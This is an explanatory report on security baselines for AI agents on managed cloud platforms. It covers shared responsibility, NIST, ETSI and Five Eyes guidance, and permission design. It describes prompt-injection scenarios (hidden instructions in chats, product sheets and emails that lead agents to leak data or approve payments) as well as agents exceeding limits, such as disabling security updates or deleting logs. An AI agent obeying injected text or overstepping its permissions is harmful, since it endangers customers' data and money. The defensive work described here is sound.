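# Security baselines for running foundation models and AI agents on managed cloud platforms

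## What does a managed AI platform run, and who secures which part?

A managed AI platform is a cloud service that hosts AI models or agents for customers, who configure the service but do not run its servers. Most of the models are foundation models, large models that a developer trains on broad data and many businesses then put to different uses. An agent is a program in which such a model chooses actions, such as a database query or a payment, and carries them out through tools. Three large platforms are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google sold its platform as Vertex AI until renaming it in 2026, according to THE Journal's *Google Announces New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026).

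A company that rents a managed platform hands over much of the security work but remains responsible for the rest. If it calls a model on Bedrock, it doesn't install any servers, but it still decides who may call the model, which data goes in and what an agent may do with the result. A security baseline covers these decisions by setting the minimum conditions that every deployment must meet before it goes live and while it runs. To write one, a company has to know what the platform does and where the provider's duties stop.

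### A retailer with twelve agents

Suppose a retailer runs twelve agents in one cloud account. One is public and answers shoppers' questions on the website. The other eleven serve staff, and one of them issues refunds.

A cloud account holds a customer's machines, data, settings and bills at a provider, and outsiders have no access unless the customer grants it. (The nearest equivalent is a subscription at Microsoft and a project at Google.) All twelve agents are in the same account, so the account boundary doesn't keep the support agent away from the refund agent's tools. Permissions inside the account have to do that. The retailer also chooses a region, which is a group of data centres in one part of the world. If the law requires some data to stay in the European Union, Google Cloud makes the customer responsible for keeping that data in regions there.

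Every person and program in the account acts under an identity, which the cloud checks on each call. A program usually takes on a role, an identity with a set of permissions and no lasting password. The role an agent uses to call other services is its execution role. The cloud issues this role temporary credentials, which are access keys that expire after minutes or hours. The agent's code collects them from an internal address called the metadata service.

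This spares developers from writing passwords into their code. But according to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, a guide to the part of Bedrock that runs agents, any code or person inside the agent's machine can fetch the execution role's credentials from that address. A malicious software library inside the support agent can therefore use the same permissions as the retailer's own code.

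A private network is a set of addresses that the public internet cannot reach directly, and the retailer would normally keep its order database on one. An encryption key is a secret value that turns stored data into unreadable text and back, so anyone with permission to use the key and fetch the data can read it.

The retailer can also grant permission to use the support agent without granting permission to manage it. Its website only has to send the agent questions, whereas a developer who manages the agent can replace its code, change its instructions or give it a different role. AWS provides separate network addresses for the two kinds of call. A thief who steals the website's permissions can therefore send the agent questions, but would need a developer's permissions to rebuild it.

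### One request, from the shopper and back

A shopper asks the support agent where an order is and whether the shoes in it can still go back.

1. The retailer's website checks who the shopper is and passes the question to the agent runtime, the isolated environment in which the platform executes an agent's code. A session number goes along to mark the conversation.
2. The runtime starts a machine for the session. On AWS this is a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor share, memory and file system.
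3. The agent's code assembles a prompt from the retailer's standing instructions, the question and anything relevant from the agent's memory. Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack*, the work of a security vendor's researchers, describes two sorts of memory on AWS: a short-term one for the current conversation, and a long-term one that several agents and sessions can share.
4. The code sends the prompt to the model endpoint, the network address at which the platform serves the model. Text comes back, either an answer or a request to use a tool.
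5. Here the text requests the returns policy and the status of the order. The code finds the policy in the retrieval store, a searchable collection of the retailer's documents, and calls the order system with its execution role's temporary credentials.
6. The code adds both results to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model produces an answer.
7. The answer travels back to the website. When the session ends, AWS shuts down the microVM and wipes its working memory. Anything that the code saved to long-term memory remains.

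The model only produces text. The agent's code acts on that text and opens the order database, using whatever permissions the execution role has. The model also can't keep one shopper's data from another. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a guide to sorting AI projects by how much of the model a customer owns, states that foundation models "have no concept of access control" over data inside them or in the prompt. If the code puts another shopper's address into the prompt, the address may appear in the answer. Access decisions therefore have to come before the data reaches the model.

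By step 6 the prompt mixes text from the retailer, the shopper, the document collection and the order system. Prompt injection exploits that mixture with text, often hidden in a document or web page, that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A shopper could type such text into the chat window, or it could enter the retrieval store in a supplier's product sheet without anyone at the retailer noticing.

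### What belongs in a baseline

The retailer's baseline might require that none of the twelve agents has a role that allows it to call a service outside its task. Someone can check before launch whether each agent meets this condition.

In a risk assessment, by contrast, people estimate what could go wrong with a particular system and how much it would matter, and then set priorities. Microsoft advises customers to repeat the assessment because models, uses and attackers all change. The retailer might conclude from its assessment that large refunds need a human approver. The baseline would still cover the stock-keeping agent, even if no one had raised concerns about it.

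A security baseline includes more than filters on a model's input and output, though people confuse the two. AWS illustrates the difference by following a chat message with a hidden instruction to reveal every credit card number through ten groups of controls. Some are filters that detect suspicious wording in the message or remove card numbers from the answer. Others do not depend on wording. For example, the agent has permission to read the product catalogue but not to query the payments database, so the query fails however persuasive the message is. AWS adds that its checks for fabricated answers would not stop the agent from retrieving real card data, so the permission rule has to. AWS sells all ten groups of controls, and its illustration is no substitute for a test, but the distinction between filters and controls that do not depend on wording applies on any platform.

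AWS calls fixed controls like these, which sit outside the agent, a "security box" and says that "Model manipulation cannot bypass these controls." That is true for actions the box forbids. But the refund agent must be allowed to send refunds, so an attacker can manipulate it into refunding the wrong person without breaking any permission rule. A filter or a human approver is still useful against that kind of attack.

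Google Cloud observes that cloud products change constantly and customers struggle to keep up, which seems reason enough to set a fixed minimum. Google also argues that most cloud breaches result from misconfiguration, and that customers need a secure configuration to start from. The support for "most" is thin. Google cites a Cloud Security Alliance list that ranks misconfiguration third but does not count breaches, and a provider has its own reasons to blame customers' settings.

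### Where the provider's part ends

Cloud providers have long divided security duties by type of service. With infrastructure, the customer rents bare machines and secures nearly everything on them. With a platform, the provider also runs the operating systems, and the customer brings applications and data. With finished software, such as Microsoft's Copilot assistants, the provider runs the application too. In Microsoft's general model, customers are responsible for their data, devices, accounts and access management whichever type of service they use.

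For AI, Microsoft adds a framework with three layers. The platform layer runs the AI model, the application layer connects it to users, data and plugins, and the usage layer covers how people use it. Whoever performs a task generally secures it. For Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application stack, including plugins and safety systems. On its AI platform services, Microsoft and the customer share responsibility for the model's design, tuning and integration.

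Microsoft has a separate responsibility model for autonomous agents, which places much of the responsibility on the agent's builder. The reasons are clear from Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth*, which distinguishes the model, the safety system around it, the application, and the way the product presents itself to users. The application is "the only layer builders fully control". Builders decide there which tools and data an agent can use, how permissions work and when a person must step in, so two companies using the same model and tools can end up with very different security.

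The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, notes in its proposed *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) that AWS had published no AI responsibility model by May 2026. AWS instead divides the duties product by product, and its list for AgentCore Runtime is more concrete than Microsoft's layers. Google Cloud has a comparable but more general list for its renamed platform.

| | Microsoft, AI services | AWS, AgentCore Runtime | Google Cloud, Agent Platform |
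|---|---|---|---|
| Provider secures | AI infrastructure, model hosting, platform-level safeguards | Hardware, isolation between microVMs, base network, operating-system kernel | Data centres, network, the platform and its monitoring |
| Customer secures | Data, identities, access, the way the organisation applies AI | Agent code, permissions, network settings, the match between sessions and users | Access to its data and services, its applications, the monitoring of those applications |
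| Prompt injection | Customer mitigates the risk; Microsoft supplies built-in filters | Customer prevents it | No separate entry |

The three broadly agree on who secures what, but they differ in how much detail they give. One important detail is that AWS does not check that a session belongs to the person using it, so the retailer's own website has to record which session belongs to which shopper. If the website attaches a shopper to somebody else's session, the shopper may read a stranger's conversation even if the isolation between microVMs works perfectly.

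Google also promotes "shared fate", under which the provider helps customers meet their duties with ready-made secure configurations, advice and access to cyber-insurance. Customers are still responsible for access, applications and monitoring under the list for the AI platform.

Responsibility for prompt injection is contested, and CoSAI would divide it among four parties. In its example, an attacker gets past a chatbot's safeguards and obtains personal data from a connected database. The model's developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for the isolation that contains the damage. The application's developer is accountable for input checks and for the data access that let the chatbot reach the records. The organisation that deployed the chatbot should have classified the data and decided what the chatbot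 could see.

Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), written by someone at a security company, says AI vendors "almost universally" rejected his colleagues' reports of flaws, with prompt injection among the matters they called out of scope. A security company benefits if vendors seem to leave a wide gap in protection, but the account fits AWS's list, which makes prevention the customer's responsibility without qualification. The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, released its own responsibility model for agents within four weeks of CoSAI's, so the industry has yet to settle on one division. CoSAI's model seems to describe more fairly how such an incident happens, but the difference matters little to the retailer in practice. The retailer controls only the last two of CoSAI's four parts, and it has to set them on the assumption that an injection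 will sometimes succeed.

### How the customer's share grows

The retailer has the least responsibility when it only calls a hosted model, for example to draft product descriptions. It chooses the model, controls who can call it, decides what goes into prompts and checks the output, while the provider runs the rest.

Hosting a custom model adds the training data and the finished model to that list. In its scoping matrix, AWS advises customers to classify such a model at the level of the most sensitive data used to train it, and to let only people with clearance for that level use it. Fully removing a customer's records from a model requires deleting them from the training data and training again. The retailer may also have to keep the surrounding software current. Google, for example, publishes patched images but leaves customers to make sure they run the latest ones. Microsoft recommends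 finished software first, a platform if that falls short, and custom models only for organisations with deep expertise.

With an agent, the retailer must also secure the agent's code, tools, execution role, network routes, memory and sessions, even when the model behind it is an ordinary hosted one. Ready-made parts reduce this work but do not change who is responsible for what. AWS offers a managed harness, the code that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls, but anyone who passes its login can reach every tool on it, so AWS leaves the customer to decide who may call it and to check what they send. Microsoft's Agent 365, a management layer for agents, provides identity, policy and monitoring, but Microsoft states that it does not enforce how an agent behaves while running. Curry and Beanish explain in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* that, on Google's platform,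 the application's developer is mainly responsible for obtaining a user's consent to an agent's actions.

How much this involves depends on how freely the agent can act. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* has four levels, and the retailer could have agents at all of them. A support agent that only looks up orders has no agency in AWS's sense, because it changes nothing. A refund agent that prepares a payment and waits for a clerk's approval has prescribed agency. If a clerk starts the agent and it then pays refunds within fixed limits on its own, it has supervised agency. An agent that monitors the returns desk and starts refunds unprompted has full agency, for which AWS calls for constant behavioural monitoring and automatic containment.

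CoSAI's matrix of duties is little help with this growth, because only one of its five rows, the one for the model, changes between a managed platform and an agent platform. CoSAI's text on autonomy is more informative. The user or the organisation is accountable for an agent when a person starts each of its actions, and the application's developer is accountable when the agent works under approval or supervision. At the two highest of CoSAI's six autonomy levels, the supplier of the agent platform shares accountability with the developer. AWS's list includes no such transfer and leaves the customer responsible for everything that runs inside the microVM. For fully autonomous agents, CoSAI recommends that customers write the supplier's accountability into the contract. Without such a clause, a retailer should expect to be accountable for every refund its agent decides to make.

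## What do governments and standards bodies ask for before deployment?

A company writing a baseline can start from several public documents, but none is a finished checklist for agents on a managed AI platform, and most are voluntary. In May 2026, six government security agencies issued a guide to agents, which is the closest match to the retailer's needs. The US standards agency is adapting its general catalogue of security measures to AI, and Europe has a standard that covers many kinds of AI systems.

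### The six agencies' guide to agents

The six agencies come from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, describes five kinds of risk and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more permissions than its task requires. In the agencies' scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent, which delays detection. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for cases where someone with few permissions gets a program with many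 to act for them.

The scenario for design and configuration risks closely resembles the retailer's situation. A company adds an outside scheduling component to its support agent without properly reviewing what the component can access. The system checks permissions once, at start-up, and reuses the result, so an attacker who controls the component can use account functions that should need a fresh check each time. Because the agents are poorly separated, the attacker can then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on every call would have prevented the misuse of account functions, and proper separation would have kept the attacker from reaching the other agents.

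Behaviour risks arise when an agent does harm within its permissions. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. One agent's invented answer can become another's input, and a malicious tool can send instructions back to the model. Accountability risks appear after something has gone wrong. If several agents contributed to a wrong payment and each kept separate logs, the company may be unable to tell which one caused it.

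An appendix lists 18 measures that a company should consider before it introduces agents, ten on design and eight on development. Four of the design measures deal with permissions. The agencies want each role to have the minimum access, limited to specific resources, operations and times. They also want credentials to expire when the job is done, and extra rights for a sub-task to end with that sub-task. The other design measures include strong authentication, an isolated environment with encryption, and integrity checks on messages. The development measures include using only components that the owner fully understands, managing supplier risk and rehearsing the response to an incident.

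Some of these would work in a baseline unchanged. The retailer can check whether an agent's credentials expire when its job ends, but "strong authentication" doesn't specify what counts as strong. The appendix also has no entry for keeping logs, installing patches or limiting the outside addresses that an agent may contact. A retailer that used only the appendix as its launch checklist would miss logging, which the main text covers in detail.

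### The advice to keep to low-risk tasks

The agencies advise that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." Taken literally, this would rule out the retailer's refund agent and probably the support agent, since it handles shoppers' names and addresses. The agencies also suggest that a company consider dropping a low-value process before automating it.

Many organisations already use agents in ways that the advice would forbid. The agencies observe that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made the same point when it announced the guide, though neither source gives figures.

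The guide also has measures for riskier work, such as requiring several agents to agree and a person to approve before a high-stakes action. Those measures would have little purpose if everyone kept to low-risk tasks, so the advice to do so seems to be meant as a starting point. In their conclusion, the agencies likewise tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and to plan for unexpected behaviour until security practices and standards mature.

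The retailer could apply this by sorting each agent's actions by likely impact and how easily staff can reverse them. The refund agent might at first only draft refunds for a clerk, then pay small ones itself if it performs well. The agencies don't set a minimum standard for sensitive work, such as the refund size above which a person must decide.

### How NIST adapts a general catalogue

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, builds on existing rules. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security measures, or controls, for any information system. NIST also publishes ready-made sets of these controls, including a "moderate" baseline for systems whose failure would cause serious but not catastrophic harm.

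A control overlay adapts the catalogue to one type of system. NIST (2026) explained the method in an outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies things, such as which machine will fail next:

1. NIST matches known attacks on AI systems to controls in the catalogue.
2. It identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, on the assumption that the organisation follows the moderate baseline.
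3. It tailors the controls to the type of system by filling in blanks, changing the wording or adding explanation.

The catalogue's control on vulnerability scanning lets each organisation decide how often to scan. The outline suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on risk. For least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs, NIST adds that organisations should consider a separate identity for each training pipeline and each service that runs a model. Each service account should then have access to only specific datasets, models and computing resources.

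The outline works through 11 controls as examples and proposes more than 40 others. Six of the 11 are absent from the moderate baseline, including a control against data leaving the system. NIST adds explanation to all 11, but it fills in a blank for only one and rewrites none of the requirements, so the overlay so far mostly explains how to apply existing rules to AI. The overlay also assumes that an organization has already adopted the moderate baseline. A small retailer that hasn't would get the additions without the controls they build on, and NIST has asked reviewers whether the assumption is right.

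NIST plans five overlays in four volumes. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), listed no full draft of any of them when it was last updated on 20 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, following an executive order in September. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages security engineering and risk management at NIST, expected the first drafts within months, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

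| Overlay | Planned volume | Draft expected, as of May 2026 | Published by 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | A | Summer 2026 | Outline, January 2026 |
| Generative AI, such as chat assistants | B | 2026 or 2027 | Description of the use case |
| AI developers | C | 2026 or 2027 | Description of the use case |
| Single agent | D | Late summer to early autumn 2026 | Description of the use case |
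| Several agents working together | D | Late summer to early autumn 2026 | Description of the use case |

The schedule had slipped before. NIST originally aimed to release its first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but the January outline moved the release to the quarter ending in June 2026. NIST still planned to finish the series in 2027. The retailer mainly needs the last volume, which covers agents.

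NIST is further along with a related document, a classification of attacks on AI systems and the measures against them. It released a draft of a new edition, focused on agents, on 9 November 2026, and comments are open until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The method for the overlays begins with an earlier edition, so the new one could provide a better list of attacks for the agent volume.

### The European standard and the British code behind it

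The UK government wrote its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) partly as the basis for an international standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned it first into a technical specification and then, in December 2025, into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The government promised to update its code to match. In January 2026, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, still described that update as coming soon.

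ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal, and indicates who is mainly responsible for each. Only one principle, on communicating with users and others the system affects, comes under deployment. Most of what the retailer must do before launch, including securing the infrastructure, checking suppliers and testing the system, therefore appears under design and development.

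ETSI's main addition is a set of requirements for after launch. AI News reports that a major update, such as retraining a model on new data, counts as a new version and requires new security tests. Operators must also check their logs for gradual changes in behaviour that could indicate a breach, and must securely dispose of data and configuration details when they retire a model. A companion specification explains how to assess a system against the standard, which should help companies that want an outside check.

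The standard is less helpful on agents. ETSI's definitions cover prompts, guardrails and training data, but not agents. An accompanying guide works through particular uses. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) names some of them, including a customer chatbot, a fraud detector and a law firm's research tool. The chatbot resembles the retailer's support agent, but none of these examples resembles an agent that sends money.

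*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, is for organisations that run AI systems developed by somebody else. The six agencies still list it as further reading. Their 2026 guide extended the advice to agents, with measures for an agent's identity, its tools and its dealings with other agents.

### How specific the documents are

In the table below, "specific" means that a reviewer could turn the advice into a yes-or-no check with little extra work. "General" means that the company must first decide what the advice requires. The British code and the standard based on it share a column.

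| | Six agencies' guide | NIST outline for predictive AI | ETSI standard and UK code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Specific: a separate identity for each agent, credentials that expire with the job | Specific: unshared identities for pipelines and services | General: part of securing the infrastructure |
| Network | General: isolate agents and separate high-risk ones | General: prevent data from leaving the system | General: part of securing the infrastructure |
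| Data | General: encryption, input checks, measures against data loss | Partly specific: limit each service account to specific datasets | Partly specific: document data and prompts, dispose of data securely |
| Logging | Specific: record tool calls, memory use and decisions; give agents no write access to logs | Partly specific: monitor all model activity and send alerts by severity | Partly specific: study logs for gradual changes in behaviour |
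| Patching | General: check that outside components are up to date | Partly specific: scan at deployment and after significant changes | Partly specific: update regularly, retest after major changes |

Advice on identity is the most developed, at least in the two American and allied documents, and advice on networks is the least. The retailer would learn that it should isolate the support agent, but not whether the agent may contact a parcel company's website. Neither the six agencies nor NIST's outline gives a patching deadline in days. The retailer has to make those decisions itself, though cloud providers' own benchmarks cover individual settings.

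### Who has to comply

The six agencies' guide is advice, the British code is voluntary, and NIST states that organisations "are not required to use the provided overlays." National standards bodies had a formal duty to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting standard by 30 September 2026. The ETSI standard binds a company only if a law or contract refers to it. For example, a large customer could write it into its contract with the retailer.

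FIPS 200, a mandatory US federal standard, requires federal agencies to choose controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue for most of their systems. Cloud providers that want federal customers also go through FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services, which has long based its requirements on the same catalogue. Neither rule binds an ordinary retailer. FedRAMP authorisation covers the provider's service, but a federal agency must still secure the roles and settings of any AI agent it builds there.

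The EU's AI Act is law, but its cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Article 15 will require these systems to withstand attempts to alter their behaviour, with measures against poisoned training data and misleading inputs where appropriate. The duty falls on the system's provider, which can be a company that builds a system and uses it under its own name. A retailer's parcel-tracking agent would not normally be high-risk. If the retailer built an agent to rank job applicants in the EU, it would probably be the provider of a high-risk system, even if a cloud company hosted the model.

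An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. ETSI hopes that its standard will help companies meet the duties. But two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for the standards that will support the Act, so a company can't assume that meeting ETSI's standard will be enough.

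### Ordinary security or separate rules?

The six agencies argue that organisations should handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks and so face many of the same threats as other systems. Existing frameworks also include proven methods, such as access management and incident response. NIST reached a similar view after commenters urged it not to recreate what already exists, but it also saw a "critical need" for overlays that deal with particular types of AI.

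The British government and ETSI argue for separate rules for AI. ETSI (2026) calls AI "a distinct cybersecurity challenge" and cites poisoned training data and prompt injection through outside content. A conventional vulnerability scanner looks for known software flaws, so it would not flag a supplier's product sheet that contains an instruction for the retailer's agent to reveal an address.

Agents can also cause incidents without an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers cases in which an agent breaks its operator's rules when neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. These voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. They draw on ordinary incident response and add steps such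 as verifying that the agent is contained before it resumes work. An incident plan that covers only intruders would leave the retailer unprepared for a refund agent that exceeds its limits on its own.

The two sides partly agree. ETSI treats AI security as a subset of cyber security, and the six agencies concede that rules designed for people don't always suit agents. Neither side offers evidence that its arrangement leads to fewer incidents. For the retailer, a single baseline with extra conditions for agents seems better, because the support agent's role, network and logs belong to the same cloud account as everything else. A separate AI team could write good rules about prompts and still overlook a role that lets the agent read the payments database.

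## What identity and permissions should an agent have?

The retailer's twelve agents should run under twelve separate identities, each with permissions for its own job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to make every agent a "distinct principal", an identity with keys or certificates that no other agent holds. AWS gives similar advice and warns against copying a person's identity for an agent, because the copy would probably allow far more than the agent's task requires.

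### What the retailer loses with a shared identity

Suppose all twelve agents share one execution role. The role needs every permission that any of them needs, so the support agent, which is open to the public, can also issue refunds. If the retailer cuts the role back to what the support agent needs, the refund agent stops working. Teleport, which sells identity tools, describes the same dilemma when people share one role to use an agent's tools. The company must either grant the role too many permissions or hinder the users who need more.

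Sharing a role also makes it hard to trace actions and costs to a single agent. If a wrong refund goes out, the log shows that the shared role sent it, but not which of the twelve agents was responsible. Bedrock customers have been able to split their model bills by role since April 2026, but the split is meaningless when several applications share a role, according to *Amazon Bedrock*, a review of the platform by the consultancy The Scale Factory. And if the retailer suspects that an attacker has taken over one agent, it can't withdraw the role's permissions without stopping the other eleven.

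An agent that borrows a developer's login can do anything the developer can, which may include replacing the code of other agents. The log then shows the developer's name beside actions the developer never took. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a partial remedy for coding agents that run on engineers' laptops. Tools such as Claude Code and Codex attach a session number to the commands they start. A company's login service can use that number to record whether a person or an agent asked for access, and AWS can carry the record into its activity log. An administrator could then trace a missing storage bucket to one agent session. The method assumes that agents don't hide what they are, which Steele thinks is generally safe. It also leaves the agent with all of the developer's permissions, so it is more useful for investigating damage than for limiting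 it.

### How a cloud decides whether to allow an action

On AWS, permissions come from policies, which are lists of statements that allow or deny particular actions on particular resources. AWS refuses every request unless a policy allows it, except when the request comes from the account's all-powerful root user. AWS (2025) sets out the checks that follow. For an agent, four kinds of policy matter most:

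- The role's own policy grants permissions, such as looking up orders.
- A permissions boundary is a ceiling that an administrator sets for the role. It grants nothing itself.
- A session policy is a narrower limit that a program can attach when it requests temporary credentials for the role.
- Organisation limits apply across all the accounts that a company groups together. Some restrict identities and others restrict resources.

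Within one account, the result is roughly:

effective permissions = (role policy ∩ boundary ∩ session policy ∩ organisation limits) − explicit denials

The symbol ∩ means that an action has to be on every list. AWS calls this the "intersection". If the retailer hasn't set a boundary or a session policy, that term doesn't apply.

The refund agent's role policy, for example, allows it to look up orders, send refunds and change prices, although it only needed to change prices for an earlier project. An administrator has set a permissions boundary that covers only orders and refunds, so the agent can't change prices. When the agent is working for a clerk who only answers questions, the retailer's software requests credentials with a session policy that limits the agent to looking up orders.

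AWS looks for denials first, and a single one is enough for it to refuse a request. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* gives the example of an employee named Carlos who tries to save a file in a storage bucket for logs. AWS refuses the request because it finds a statement that denies it.

The formula has an exception for some resources, such as storage buckets, that carry their own policies listing who may use them. Within the same account, permission in the bucket's policy is usually enough, even if the role's policy doesn't mention the bucket. A reviewer who reads only the support agent's role policy could therefore miss a bucket that the agent can open. The boundary and the session policy still limit access if the bucket's policy names the role, but not if it names one particular session of the role. Explicit denials and organisation limits apply in both cases.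 Encryption keys are stricter, because a key's own policy must always allow access.

Azure and Google Cloud also deny access by default and let a denial override a grant, but lower levels inherit grants from higher ones, whereas AWS's organisation limits never grant anything. An Azure administrator assigns a role at some level, such as a whole subscription or a single database, and the agent receives it for that level and everything below. Google's grants pass from organisation to folder to project. On Azure or Google Cloud, a reviewer therefore has to check the levels above the agent's subscription or project as well as the agent's own entry.

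### Two policies for the support agent

Suppose each of the twelve agents has one memory store, and the account contains 18 tools, including order lookup, refunds and price changes. The support agent needs to read and write its own memory and to look up orders. (It also needs its model and the returns documents, which both policies below treat identically.)

A developer in a hurry might use wildcards, symbols that stand for any action or any resource. The wildcard policy lets the agent take every action on every memory store and call every tool. The narrow policy allows the support agent only the order lookup and the two actions it needs on its own memory store.

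| | Wildcard policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stores it can read | 12 | 1 |
| Memory stores it can write to | 12 | 1 |
| Memory stores it can delete | 12 | 0 |
| Tools it can call | 18 | 1 |
| Total permissions | 54 | 3 |

Under the wildcard policy, an attacker who took over the support agent could read what staff had told the other eleven agents, plant false information in their memories and send refunds. The support agent's access also grows without anyone editing the policy. If the retailer adds a thirteenth agent with its own memory store and one new tool, the support agent gains four permissions, whereas under the narrow policy it still has only three in total. Wildcards save developers time, and AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore put them in its default roles.

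The narrow policy grants only three permissions, but it can still expose many people's data because it limits the agent to a particular store and tool, not to a particular shopper. An attacker could read every conversation in the support agent's store, and could look up any order if the order tool accepts any order number.

### How a user borrows an agent's permissions

A warehouse worker at the retailer is not allowed to issue refunds but may ask the refund agent about returned parcels. Suppose the worker asks it to refund a friend's order. The agent calls the payment system under its own role, and the cloud allows the call because that role may issue refunds. Nothing checks whether the worker is authorized to request one.

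This is the confused deputy problem again, as with the purchasing agent in the six agencies' guide. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give another example, an agent that installs software updates and has write access across the company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider isn't in the IT group allowed to delete them. The agencies also mention a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it only needs to see those of the person asking.

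A narrower role would help in both of these examples, because an update agent doesn't need to delete logs. It wouldn't help with the refund agent, which needs the refund permission for the clerks who are entitled to use it, so the payment system has to identify the person making each request.

### The agent's own authority and the user's

An agent acts under its own authority when the cloud checks only the agent's role. This suits the stock-keeping agent, which might run overnight without anyone asking it to. With delegated authority, the agent carries proof of the user it is working for, and the service checks that user's permissions too. AgentCore Identity, an AWS service from 2025, supports both, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon releases identity and access management service for agentic AI*. It also handles who may call the agent separately from what the agent may call.

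AWS's *Trusted identity propagation overview* explains one way to pass the user's identity along. Each request includes the user's identity, the service they want to use and the scope of access, such as read-only. The receiving service uses this information and the user's own permissions to decide whether to allow the request, and the logs record who looked at which data. If the retailer's payment system worked this way, it would check the warehouse worker's permissions and reject the refund request.

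The user's identity can be lost between the agent and the tool. AgentCore's gateway checks requests that agents send to their tools. According to Teleport, which sells a product in this area, the gateway by default checks whether a request has the right form but doesn't pass the user's identity to the tool. The retailer can test this before launch by sending the same request as two different users and checking whether the tool receives a different identity for each.

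Delegation can also give an agent too much access. Suppose the finance director asks an agent to summarise an email, and the agent receives all of the director's permissions. A hidden instruction in the email could then cause the agent to approve a payment. It is safer to allow an action only when both the agent's role and the user's permissions permit it. The email agent's role would not include approving payments, so it could not approve one for any user.

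Shoppers have accounts with the retailer but usually no identity in its cloud, so the order tool itself has to check who is asking. The website verifies the shopper and sends a signed token with the question, and the tool takes the customer number from that token. If the tool took the number from the model's output, a shopper could see somebody else's orders by typing a different number.

There is no settled standard for agent identity and permissions yet. In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of NIST that builds example systems with technology companies, published a concept paper on agent identity. It proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents, including how an agent proves that it acts for a particular person. The center published the paper to get comments, so it contains open questions but no requirements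 that the retailer can copy into its baseline.

### Why the check belongs outside the model

A prompt injection could override an instruction telling the retailer's support agent never to reveal another customer's order. AWS also warns that the same prompt can produce a compliant answer once and a non-compliant answer the next time, so a successful test before launch doesn't show that the agent will always follow the instruction.

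AWS sells a separate check called AgentCore Policy. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) describes it as "deterministic controls that operate outside of the agent code." The gateway checks each tool call against written rules before it runs and refuses any call that no rule allows. The Scale Factory also sees a benefit in letting a company's security team manage the rules while developers manage the agents.

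Staff can write these rules in ordinary language, and AWS converts them into Cedar, its policy language, but someone still has to read the converted version. In December 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, a related service that also turns written rules into fixed checks. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* points out that "deterministic" describes how the service enforces the rules and doesn't guarantee that the rules are right.

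The gateway also can't stop a call that bypasses it. If the execution role may call the refund tool directly, a malicious software library could use the role's credentials to call it. A retailer that uses a gateway should let only the gateway call the tools, and remove those permissions from the agents' roles. In the example above, the support agent's role would lose one of its three permissions and gain permission to call the gateway.

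### Approval by a person, and permission for one task

Some actions should require a person's approval even when the agent has permission to take them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as candidates for approval. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an attacker could try to persuade the agent that a particular refund, for example, is routine and can go ahead without approval.

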